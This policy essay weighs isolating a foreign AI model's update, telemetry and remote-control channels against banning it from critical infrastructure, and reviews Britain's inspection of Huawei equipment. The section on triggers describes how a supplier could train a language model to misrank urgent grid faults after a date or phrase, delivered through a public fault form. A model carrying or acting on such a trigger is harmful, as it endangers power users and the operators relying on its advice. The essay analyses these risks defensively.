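# Isolating Update, Telemetry and Remote-Control Channels as an Alternative to Banning Foreign AI in Critical Infrastructure

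## What foreign AI in a critical system is made of, and who can reach it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy, such as electricity, water, telecoms, transport and hospitals. The companies and public bodies that run these systems have begun to use large AI models to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise control-room staff. Most of them have to get those models from abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China. A French water company therefore depends on the United States or China, and an American company that wants a strong model to run on its own machines will often end up with a Chinese one.

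Governments worry that the state behind a foreign supplier could use the supplier's AI model to spy on critical systems or sabotage them. One option is exclusion, which bans buying or using the supplier's products and sometimes orders operators to remove what they have already installed. Another is channel isolation, in which operators keep the model but remove or take control of the paths through which the supplier could update, observe or command it. Whether isolation can replace exclusion depends first on what an installed AI system consists of and who can access each part.

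### The layers of an installed system

A hypothetical regional electricity operator runs a Chinese model on its own servers. Field crews and customers send in fault reports. The model sorts them by urgency, compares each one with equipment manuals and past repairs, and suggests what to fix. An engineer reads the suggestion and decides. In this basic version, the model connects only to the operator's office systems. In a riskier version, it can also send switching commands, which open and close the switches that route current through the network. This connects it to operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

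The model is a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes them as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, and the largest downloadable models now have trillions. The weights do not change during use, only when someone replaces the file or trains the model further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, notes that most models described as open come with only their weights, whereas a fully open-source release would include the code and training data. With only the weights, the electricity operator can copy, run and modify its model, but cannot retrace how the model came to behave as it does.

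Weights do nothing until a program runs them. That program loads them onto the processors, passes in the fault report as text and returns the reply. It is ordinary software with its own bugs and patches, and it often comes from someone other than the model's developer. The application around it consists of the instructions the operator gives the model, the manuals and old tickets the model consults, and the tools it may use. The basic version and the variant differ only in the application, because the operator has added a tool that sends switching commands to the variant. Their weights could be identical. All of this software runs on hardware, meaning the servers, their processors and the built-in software that starts and manages them.

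*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Australia's science agency CSIRO, defines the AI supply chain more broadly still, including training data, cloud providers and update channels. It warns that a compromise anywhere in the chain can affect otherwise independent organisations at the same time. In its example, which is close to the one above, a transmission operator installs a supplier's assistant for incident triage and maintenance planning. An attacker corrupts a document source or a model update upstream, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, which a tired operator short of time may accept. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that an attacker can cause the same bad advice by corrupting either the model or a manual the assistant uses.

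"Chinese AI" may thus describe only one layer of a system. The electricity operator's weights are Chinese, but its processors may be American and a local contractor may have built its application. Luong also reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so a product with a European or American name may well contain Chinese weights.

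### Three arrangements

The supplier's access to the system depends mostly on where the model runs and who maintains it. A hosted model runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers. Its weights stay there, and the operator sends it text over a network. A supplier-managed installation runs in the operator's building, but the supplier installs, monitors and repairs it, usually over a remote connection. With a self-hosted open-weight model, the operator downloads the weights and runs them on computers it controls.

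| | Hosted model | Supplier-managed installation | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The supplier, with or without notice | The supplier, through updates; the operator as far as the contract allows | The operator |
| Who can see its data | The supplier, and the cloud company if there is one | The operator; the supplier through fault data and support sessions | The operator |
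| Who can switch it off | The supplier or the cloud company; the operator can only stop using it | The operator; the supplier through its remote connection or the licence | The operator |

Reaching a model through a cloud company gives an operator less protection than it might expect. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after a US export-control order. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses using those models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier.

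Supplier-managed installations vary the most. A supplier may promise to keep operational data on site but still need an engineer to log in to diagnose a fault, and the engineer can then see much of what is stored on the machine. If the software must renew its licence online, the supplier can disable it by withholding renewal, even if the licence wasn't designed for that purpose. The operator can always disconnect the system, but it then loses the support it pays for.

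The self-hosted column holds for the developer of the weights, but not necessarily for other firms. Those that supply the operating system, the servers and the program that runs the model may each have a route into the system, and the electricity operator has to find these routes itself. It also has to do the work a supplier would have done, including testing new versions and noticing when the model gets worse.

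### Update channel, telemetry and remote-control path

An update channel is the path by which new weights, software or settings reach an installed system. A laptop uses one to download a security patch. Telemetry is data about use, faults or content that a system sends back to its supplier, such as a web browser's crash reports. A remote-control path, which engineers also call a management channel, is any connection through which someone outside can administer, change or stop a system. A helpdesk technician uses one to take over an employee's screen.

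In the electricity operator's case, the update channel might be a script that fetches each new release of the model. Telemetry might be a seemingly harmless error log that includes text from the fault report that caused the error, including the substation's name. The remote-control path might be an account that the server's installer kept for support work and nobody remembered to close.

Updating, telemetry and remote control are separate functions, but a single connection can perform all three. A support tool that sends out error logs can often receive patches and accept commands as well, so an operator that believes it has allowed only telemetry may also have allowed updates and remote control. An update channel can also work without a live connection, as when an engineer carries a new weights file into the building on a memory stick. In that case, isolation changes who starts the transfer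 and who checks the file before it is installed.

### Why the supplier's home state matters

A government with authority over a supplier can give it orders, and through it may be able to see, change or stop anything the supplier can. This is why governments use the term "high-risk vendor" for a supplier they judge open to pressure from a hostile state, whatever the quality of its products.

The legal basis for the worry about Chinese suppliers is the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 10 covers intelligence work both in China and abroad. Articles 16 and 17 allow intelligence officers to enter restricted premises, examine files, and requisition communications equipment and buildings.

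Article 14 of China's intelligence law lets the agencies "request" support from organisations and citizens, as translated in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, or "require" it, as translated by China Justice Observer, a portal on Chinese law. The difference matters less than it seems to, because under Article 28 anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks dismissal, up to fifteen days' detention or prosecution.

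Article 8 of the law requires agencies to act lawfully and respect the rights of individuals and organisations. But Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, judged the obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and a company that wanted to refuse would find little in the text to rely on. No article mentions AI or software updates, and the law's existence is not evidence that Beijing has ever made such a demand of an AI developer. The law supports the narrower claim that a Chinese supplier with a live channel into a foreign grid could be legally required to let its government use that channel and to keep this secret.

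The supplier's nationality is an imperfect guide to this exposure. The US counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that Chinese law may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts. An American product with a support team in Shanghai could therefore carry some of the same risk.

For Europe, the United States is a foreign supplier too, and it has its own legal powers to obtain data from its providers, with more involvement by courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* traces one of these powers to a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, which Congress settled in 2018. A US provider that receives a warrant must now disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control" (statutory wording quoted by Bitkower and Orpett), wherever the data are stored. Intelligence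 agencies, rather than the police, use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to require US communications and cloud providers to hand over the messages of non-Americans abroad. That authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under a one-year court certification while Congress argues over renewal.

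At a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, PPC Land reported. He added that no such transfer had ever happened, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

The word "control" applies differently to the three arrangements. The supplier possesses the operator's prompts if it hosts the model, but not if the operator does. If the model runs on a machine in the operator's building and the supplier has an administrator's login, the supplier arguably controls what is on the machine.

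Washington can also cut off supply. The Commerce Department may send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export-licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. How far that power extends is unsettled. Model weights are the clearest case, because giving them to a foreigner transfers the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model is different, because the user sees only answers, not the weights or source code, and because the department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. That argument may eventually win in court, but it would not have kept a control room's assistant running in the meantime.

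Europeans disagree about how seriously to take this. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the fears are overblown, because the June order was a hasty response to an alleged security flaw and a White House bent on coercing allies has less self-destructive ways to do it. But Reiners also reports that the EU's most senior digital official went to Washington to ask for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and came back with nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where, despite decades of alliance, the possibility that the United States might deny GPS in a crisis led Europe to build Galileo. Their argument is the better one for an electricity operator, because it has to plan for rare events and a government's intentions can change faster than a control room can replace its software.

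China also has export controls and could stop its firms from publishing future models. But neither government can switch off weights that an operator already holds. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, rather than relying on a download site to stay open.

### Between isolation and exclusion

Under full isolation, the electricity operator would keep its Chinese model. It would block outgoing connections from the servers, close every supplier's account, and install a new version only after its own staff had fetched and tested it. Under exclusion, it would delete the model's weights and find one from somewhere else, even if nobody outside could have reached the old model.

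Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a letter that the Little Tech Association, which represents American start-ups, sent the US government in July 2026. The association accepted that models developed, controlled or remotely operated by an entity in a hostile state's jurisdiction might warrant stricter rules in critical infrastructure. It argued that those rules should not apply to public weights that a company hosts domestically, unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continues. The association's members have an interest in this exemption because they want to keep building with foreign open models, but channel isolation draws the same distinction.

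The European Commission's draft Cloud and AI Development Act, of 3 June 2026, proposes four tiers of sovereignty for cloud services, graded by sensitivity. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that American companies cannot fully satisfy them while the CLOUD Act applies. Such a standard can exclude a supplier from the most sensitive work without naming it.

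Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", which restricts what a model may do regardless of where it came from. It combines narrow permissions, limited connections, a way to undo changes, and human approval at set points. This would change little for the fault-report assistant, because an engineer already makes the decision. In the variant, a person would have to approve the model's commands to the switches.

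## Which harms need a channel back to the supplier, and which do not

The case for letting operators keep a foreign AI model and isolate it rests on four premises:

1. To do harm, the supplier or its home state has to act after delivery.
2. Acting after delivery requires a channel into or out of the installed system.
3. The operator can find those channels and close them.
4. The risk that remains is tolerable.

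All four hold well for some kinds of harm and badly for others. If they held for every kind, a ban would take a useful product away from operators without making them safer.

| Harm | Channel it needs | Does isolation stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | A way out of the operator's network | Mostly. Data could still leave inside messages the system legitimately sends |
| Sabotage on command | A way in for the command | Only if the command comes over the supplier's connection. It could also arrive in ordinary input |
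| Withdrawal of service | Hosting, an online licence check or a remote login | Yes, for the version the operator already holds |
| Malicious update | The update channel, even if that is a memory stick | Only if the operator's checks, or a delay, catch the bad version |
| Sabotage built in before delivery | None | No. Limits on what the system may do can reduce the damage |
| Ordinary poor security | Any path an outside attacker can use | Partly. Fewer attackers can reach the flaw, but fixes arrive later |

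The best-documented cases involve data theft. *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (Lysne, 2018), a book on whether buyers can verify equipment from suppliers they distrust, describes two. In 2016 a security company found that software from the Chinese firm Adups was sending text messages, contact lists and call histories from Android phones to a server in China. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had manipulated Cisco's routers and servers to send internet traffic back to the agency, and there is no evidence that Cisco knew. A network that allows connections only to approved destinations would have blocked the phones' transmissions. The routers' transmissions would have been harder to block, because routers forward traffic as part of their normal operation.

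There is much less evidence of sabotage by suppliers. In the best-known story, a Syrian radar apparently failed just before an Israeli air strike in 2007, allegedly because a European chip maker had built a kill switch into its chips. Lysne stresses that nobody has proved this. Lysne also found no evidence that Huawei or ZTE, the Chinese telecoms-equipment makers, had misused their position against a customer. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a sabotage function may leave no trace until someone uses it.

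### Triggers that need no connection

A supplier can build all of the harmful behavior into a product before delivery. Volkswagen programmed the electronics that controlled some of its diesel engines to detect emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. In ordinary driving, the engines emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen never had to send the cars a signal, because the test conditions triggered the change.

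A date can serve the same purpose. An ordinary program can compare the server's clock with a date stored in its code. A language model has no clock, but its input often contains dates, because fault reports carry timestamps and many applications put the current date into the model's instructions. Training can make the model's reply depend on almost any pattern in its input. A supplier could therefore train a model to sort faults correctly until the reports carry dates in 2029, and then to put the most urgent ones last. The trigger could also be an odd phrase or an invented part number. Researchers have trained triggers of this kind into language models.

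A date is a poor trigger for a hostile state, because the state would have to choose it before publishing the weights, without knowing when a crisis would come or which operators would still be running that version. A trigger phrase lets the state wait, but someone then has to get the phrase to the model. That would be easy at the hypothetical electricity operator from the previous section, because anyone claiming to have a power cut could submit the phrase on the operator's fault report form. The state could therefore still send commands to the model after the operator had cut every connection to the supplier.

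A supplier can cause harm without acting after delivery. Acting later does require a channel, but isolating the update, telemetry and remote-control channels may not be enough, because the supplier may be able to use the input the system exists to process. The operator can narrow that input, for example by replacing free text with fixed choices, but cannot remove it without disabling the assistant.

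Isolation does more against a backdoor that an attacker must reach from outside than against harmful behavior already built into the system. Lysne describes an experiment in which researchers added just 1,341 logic gates, the basic switching elements of a chip, to a processor design. When a network packet with the right checksum arrived, the processor installed the packet's contents as its own built-in software, which then gave a particular username full control. To use this backdoor, an attacker must get a packet to the machine and then log in. A model trained to give bad advice after a certain date can do so without any contact from an attacker.

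### What inspection can and cannot settle

Reading a product's source code before installing it is not enough to rule out hidden triggers. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed why, using the example of a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson first altered the compiler to recognise the source code of Unix's login command. Whenever it compiled that command, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration. When the compiler recognised its own source code, it inserted both alterations into the new compiler. Thompson could then compile the altered version once and delete both alterations from the source. The compiled compiler would still pass them to each successor, while the source of both the compiler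 and the login command would look clean.

Thompson concluded that inspecting source code, however closely, cannot protect a user from untrusted code. He added that he could have planted the bug in another tool that handles programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder still to find. His demonstration shows that a program can contain a malicious bug that is absent from its source code, but not that suppliers plant such bugs in practice or that nobody could detect them.

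Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a way to detect this attack. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is one that compiles its own source. The inspector first compiles that source with a second, trusted compiler. The resulting compiler will differ from the suspect in its bytes, because a different tool made it, but it should behave identically. The inspector then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect corresponds to its source. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted. Someone still has to read and understand the source, but a match shows that what they read corresponds to the compiler in use.

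The technique can help with the ordinary software around an AI model, but not with the weights, which have no source code in this sense. The nearest equivalent is the training data and training code. An operator that had both would still have to repeat an enormously expensive training run, and the result would be another file of numbers that nobody can read line by line.

Lysne argues more broadly that much of computer security relies on comparing a suspect system with a clean copy, but here the clean copy would have to come from the supplier under suspicion. With open weights, an operator can still check that its file is identical to the one everybody else downloaded. This rules out a version doctored for that operator alone, but it doesn't show whether the common file is clean.

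Lysne also sets out a mathematical limit on inspection, building on Alan Turing's work. Suppose a checker, P, could correctly predict whether any given program will ever do some bad thing, B. A programmer could then write a program, Q, that runs P on Q's own code, stops harmlessly if P predicts that Q will do B, and does B otherwise. P is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist. The same reasoning covers programs that misbehave only after an external trigger.

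This result rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program, not one that sometimes raises a false alarm. As Lysne points out, a buyer could accept many false alarms and require suppliers to design products that pass. The result also does not strictly apply to a language model with fixed weights and limited input length, because in principle a tester could try every input. In practice there are far too many, since a fault report of 1,000 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5000 possible versions. A tester who does not know the trigger is very unlikely to hit it by chance.

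Inspection can still make cheating risky. Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring the cars' emissions rather than by analysing the chip. An electricity operator could likewise compare the model's rankings with what its crews found on site, although it might learn of a trigger only after the first bad ranking.

### Finding and closing the channels

Neither Thompson nor Lysne rules out cutting a system off. An operator can block outgoing traffic without understanding the software that generates it, but must know every cable, radio and login that connects the machine to anything else, and refuse all connections except those it has approved. That is hard work in an old building full of contractors' equipment, but far easier than proving that a program or a set of weights is harmless.

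The barrier also comes from a supplier. Lysne warns that vendors the buyer may not trust control the security functions built into chips and operating systems, and the Cisco case shows that a state can subvert the equipment that directs a network's traffic. A European operator that isolates a Chinese model behind an American firewall depends less on China but still depends on the firewall's maker. At least, the barrier should not come from the company it is meant to keep out.

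A Lawfare article on Huawei equipment argues, under the heading "Mitigation Is Impossible", that a hostile supplier can use a device it controls as a foothold to attack connected computers, and that encrypting the traffic does not prevent this. The objection is strong when an operator blocks internet access but lets the AI server reach every machine in the building, and weaker when the server can exchange data only with the fault-report system. Channel isolation therefore has to cover internal as well as external connections, particularly any connection to operational technology.

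Lysne is as doubtful about inspection as the *Lawfare* article is about mitigation, but calls containment the most promising approach. For Lysne, containment includes closing connections, but the operator must also be able to notice when a component misbehaves, limit the damage, and replace it. One method is to give several components the same task and compare their answers. If N of them may be colluding, the operator needs 2N + 1 in total, so that the uncorrupted ones can outvote them. Guarding against one corrupted model would take three models.

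Those three would have to be independent, which is difficult when so many products are derived from the same few sets of weights. Three differently branded assistants could all contain the same trigger, and a vote among them would then miss it. Lysne adds that a loss of trust in a supplier affects everything it made at once, whereas ordinary faults strike one component at a time. An operator that relies on containment therefore needs a replacement ready, and paying for one removes part of the saving from choosing the foreign model.

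### What slower updates cost

An isolated operator chooses when to install updates. If it waits, other users may discover that a new version is malicious before the operator installs it. But the operator also goes without security fixes in the meantime. A simple model shows the trade-off:

L(d) = m(1 − D(d))H + r·e·d

L(d) is the expected yearly loss when the operator waits d days before installing an update. The first term is the loss from malicious updates, where m is the number expected per year, D(d) is the share that others uncover within d days, and H is the loss from installing one. The second term is the loss from waiting, where r is the daily loss from unpatched flaws on a fully exposed system and e is the system's exposure, from 0 if no attacker can reach it to 1 if it is fully open to attack.

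The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the operator expects one malicious update every fifty years (m = 0.02), each causing 100 units of harm (H = 100), and that r = 0.1. Others expose none of the malicious updates on the day of release and 40% within 30 days. Installing at once gives an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. Waiting 30 days reduces that to 1.2, but the delay itself adds 3.0 on a fully exposed system, which brings the total to 4.2. On a well-isolated system with e = 0.05, the delay adds only 0.15, and the total is 1.35. With these numbers, a 30-day delay reduces total harm whenever e is below about 0.27. Isolation and delay therefore work better together, because isolation reduces the harm that waiting adds.

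The answer depends heavily on D(d), and researchers have measured something close to it for public software packages. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. In an earlier count by William Woodruff, reported in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of the ten attacks had a window of less than a week. Seven days is also the most popular choice among early users of a delay feature on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found it in nearly two-thirds of the configurations that set a general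 delay.

Putting these shares into the model, with the other illustrative numbers unchanged, gives very different results:

| Case | Delay | Loss at e = 1 | Loss at e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install at once | None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Illustrative case: others expose 40% | 30 days | 4.20 | 1.35 |
| Stolen credentials: others expose 36 of 41 | 1 day | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Stolen credentials: others expose 40 of 41 | 7 days | 0.75 | 0.08 |
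| Patient attacker: others expose none | 30 days | 5.00 | 2.15 |

A short wait before installing updates is worthwhile against attackers with stolen credentials, even on a fully exposed system. But those attackers were outsiders who put crude malware into packages that many people download and examine. A supplier, or a state that has penetrated one, can be much more patient. The malicious update to SolarWinds' network software in 2020 went unnoticed for months, so a 30-day delay would not have kept it out. Waiting also doesn't help if the supplier sends a doctored file to only one operator, because nobody else can examine the file and expose it.

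Waiting also relies on someone else installing the update first and finding the attack, as *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues. A few cautious electricity companies can wait without much effect on anyone. But if a regulator told every operator in the country to wait 30 days, and few others used the product, D(30) would fall towards zero.

Delaying updates also carries risk. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) studied about 350 campaigns by advanced hacking groups between 2008 and 2020 and modelled how different update policies would have performed for five common desktop products. A company that updated immediately would have had 4.9 times lower odds of compromise than one that waited a month, and 9.1 times lower than one that waited three months. Even with immediate updates, between 14% and 33% of attacks would have succeeded. The products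 included Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, which routinely open files from strangers, so the figures reflect high exposure and are weak evidence about the risk to an isolated server.

More recent evidence suggests that r is rising. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that in June 2026 the US cyber defence agency gave civilian federal agencies as little as three days to deal with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers now use AI. Agencies may fix the affected equipment, disable it or take it off the internet, so the directive accepts lower exposure as a substitute for a patch. Most organisations are much slower. Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In the model, at e = 1, a delay that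 long adds 8.7 to the expected loss, over four times the total expected loss from malicious updates.

The model omits the benefits of avoiding honest mistakes in new releases and of the operator's own testing, which might catch a bad version that nobody else has noticed. It holds H constant, although a malicious update does less damage on a machine that cannot send data out or issue commands. It measures one operator's average loss, whereas a government worries about many operators installing the same bad update in the same week. The risk from an unpatched flaw is also unlikely to grow evenly by the day, since it can jump once attackers learn how to exploit the flaw.

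The model also delays every update equally, but an operator could delay some longer than others. Di Tizio and colleagues found that a company could install only the versions that fixed publicly known flaws, 12% of the total, without significantly changing its odds of compromise. Installing fewer updates also reduces the chances of installing a malicious one, unless the attacker hides it in a security fix. For an AI system, the natural division is between the weights and the software that runs them. New weights seldom fix a flaw that would let an attacker into the server, so the operator loses little security by testing them for months. The program that loads the weights and the operating system do need prompt fixes.

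## Britain's attempt to manage Huawei equipment instead of banning it

Britain began actively managing the risk from Huawei's telecoms equipment in about 2004, and ministers did not decide to remove the company from 5G networks until 2020. In between, the government tried to show that a country can use a high-risk vendor's products safely if it inspects them, limits where operators install them and controls who can access them. Britain's effort is the longest public trial of such a policy, and the officials who ran it published its failures in unusual detail.

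### The Evaluation Centre in Banbury

In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei's UK subsidiary owned and funded the Centre, but government officials had a large say in how it worked. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, led the appointment of its senior managers. GCHQ's cyber-defence arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, unrelated to the US counterintelligence centre with the same initials), approved the list of products to examine each year. All staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months.

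From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the Centre. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators. Under the terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), members worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if they disagreed. Every year the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether the Centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. They never found a major problem. The 2019 audit found only small lapses. Huawei made some deliveries late, and it received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators had seen them.

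The staff could read Huawei's source code, test single products and build working copies of operators' networks. They numbered fewer than 40 and completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, aiming to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. They normally sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was of national significance, they could withhold the full details from Huawei until British operators had dealt with it, and they did so in 2019.

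Operators did not have to act on the results. One installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite unresolved issues with its evaluation. The operator promised to move to a later version that the Centre could assess, but had not done so by the 2018 report.

### Source code that did not match the product

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and its 2017 report both advised that the Centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks. In July 2018 the Board lowered this to "limited assurance", and it did not restore the earlier verdict in its next three reports. The main reason was that the Centre could not show that the code it inspected was the code British operators were running.

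Huawei's developers in China compiled the source code and shipped operators only the compiled file, or binary. To check that the binary came from that source code, the Centre had to compile the code itself and compare the results. This works if the product has a reproducible build, meaning that the same source and tools always give the same binary, or one whose differences an engineer can explain. If the binaries differ in ways nobody can explain, an inspector cannot tell a harmless difference from added code. Thompson's altered compiler put a password in the binary that did not appear in the source code, so inspecting the source alone would not have revealed it.

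The Centre first tried to make the match in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei delivered the full code in 2017, three months ahead of the deadline, and every new package was larger than the old one. But the builds were still not repeatable. The Centre and Huawei worked on four trial products, and by mid-2018 one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, compiled consistently. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

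The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) traced the problem to Huawei's build process. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Compilers were often long out of support, and some produced different output from identical input. Components with the same version number differed from one another. The Centre and the NCSC agreed that redesigning the whole process would be better than continuing to try to match its results.

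These faults would have mattered even if Huawei had been a British company. Huawei could not reliably say what a given build contained, so engineers who fixed a flaw in one version could not be sure the fix had reached the others. The HCSEC Oversight Board also noted that matching source code to binaries gives no assurance about engineering quality or security.

The Centre found that Huawei's engineering was poor. It compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations, the radio equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, but in places the code redefined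 a safe function's name so that it called an unsafe one. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than correcting it. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvement, but the Board saw no plan for spending it.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covers 2019, records that the Centre had matched source code to binary for eight builds. This was real progress, but Huawei had achieved it through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of the software for Huawei's 5G base stations, so the Centre had to analyse each one separately. The Centre also found critical flaws, reachable from the customer's side, in fixed-broadband equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that disabled some of the product's other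 defences.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused any of these defects. That judgment covered only the flaws it knew about, and the Centre still could not show that it had read the software in use. The findings therefore did not support Huawei's claim, in its response to that year's report, that they confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology (Huawei, 2019). An attacker might not have needed a backdoor anyway, since the NCSC thought a range of attackers could exploit the ordinary bugs.

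### The compromise of January 2020

On 28 January 2020, with assurance still "limited", the government decided to let operators keep buying Huawei equipment within strict limits. The NCSC (2020) explained the technical case in its advice to operators. It assumed that attackers would sometimes get into telecoms networks, and asked where a compromised product could do damage that nobody could contain.

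The NCSC judged that the risk from a high-risk vendor could not be managed in the network core or in the systems that manage the network. The core contains the computers that identify subscribers and decide how their traffic travels. Engineers can use the management systems to monitor and reconfigure everything else. The NCSC also excluded high-risk vendors from security functions, internet gateways and lawful interception systems. Australia had decided in 2018 that 5G made this division between core and edge unreliable.

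The NCSC capped Huawei's share of the rest of a 5G or full-fibre network at 35%. On any one 5G network, Huawei could supply no more than 35% of the base station sites, and its equipment could carry no more than 35% of the traffic. The figure balanced two risks. More Huawei equipment would make the country dependent on a company that China's intelligence law could compel to act against it, but without Huawei, British mobile networks would have had only two large suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. Unlike inspection, a cap also limits the damage if every piece of Huawei equipment fails on the same day.

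An operator could also use only one high-risk vendor per network, and only if the NCSC had designed a specific mitigation plan for that vendor. Only Huawei had such a plan. Even when British policy was at its most permissive, the NCSC advised against using any high-risk vendor, including Huawei, in sensitive networks such as the safety-related systems of a power station or other critical infrastructure.

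The Trump administration had pressed Britain to exclude Huawei and warned that intelligence sharing might suffer. Ministers replied in a statement to Parliament that, according to GCHQ, the design of public 5G networks had nothing to do with how the government shares classified data.

### How US chip sanctions undid the assurance

In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to American technology. At first the effect on Britain was manageable. In most cases the rules covered only products with more than 25% American content. Huawei had also stockpiled parts and could replace many American chips with its own designs. The NCSC knew all this when it recommended the 35% cap.

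On 15 May 2020 the US government closed that route. The new rule had no minimum threshold, and it covered chips that Huawei had designed if they were made with equipment derived from controlled American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory used such equipment, so Huawei could no longer obtain the main processors for its products, even from suppliers outside the United States.

The rule appeared to bar Huawei from sending the affected products, designs and binaries to its own inspectors, because the Evaluation Centre belonged to Huawei UK, which was itself on the Entity List. In a published summary of its analysis, the NCSC concluded that the British mitigation strategy was not viable while this lasted. Huawei remedied the problem later in 2020 by moving the Centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited.

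The larger problem was what Huawei would sell next, and the NCSC considered four possibilities. Huawei might ignore the sanctions, but it said it would not, and Britain would not have accepted it. The US government might relax them, which seemed unlikely. Huawei might switch to standard processors from other companies, but it would have to redesign finished products around unfamiliar parts, and the NCSC had little confidence, given Huawei's engineering record, that it could do this safely. The US government could also block that option with a small change to its rules. Finally, Huawei and its partners might build a chip industry without American technology, which the NCSC would normally have expected to take decades.

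If Huawei had somehow succeeded, the Centre would have been in an even worse position, because its team of about 40 would have had to examine both the new chips and the new tools that made them, with no experience of either. The NCSC thought that even with more staff, it might be impossible to gain confidence in the results.

A change of chip supplier could undo ten years of work even if the new chips were no more dangerous. The Centre had learned where particular Huawei products were weak, which let operators work around those weaknesses, but it had never established that the products were secure. The Board had said that even limited assurance was possible only because Britain understood the defects fairly well. Much of that knowledge would no longer apply once Huawei redesigned the products.

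The NCSC's revised advice of July 2020 followed this reasoning closely. The advice still covered Huawei equipment that operators already had, and any remaining stock from before the sanctions, but not the redesigned 5G products. The NCSC made a temporary exception for full-fibre equipment because excluding Huawei there would have left Nokia as the only established supplier, which it considered a greater danger. It also considered removing all Huawei equipment from British networks but found this far riskier than keeping it. Replacing so much at once would have endangered the networks and diverted operators from defending them against other attackers.

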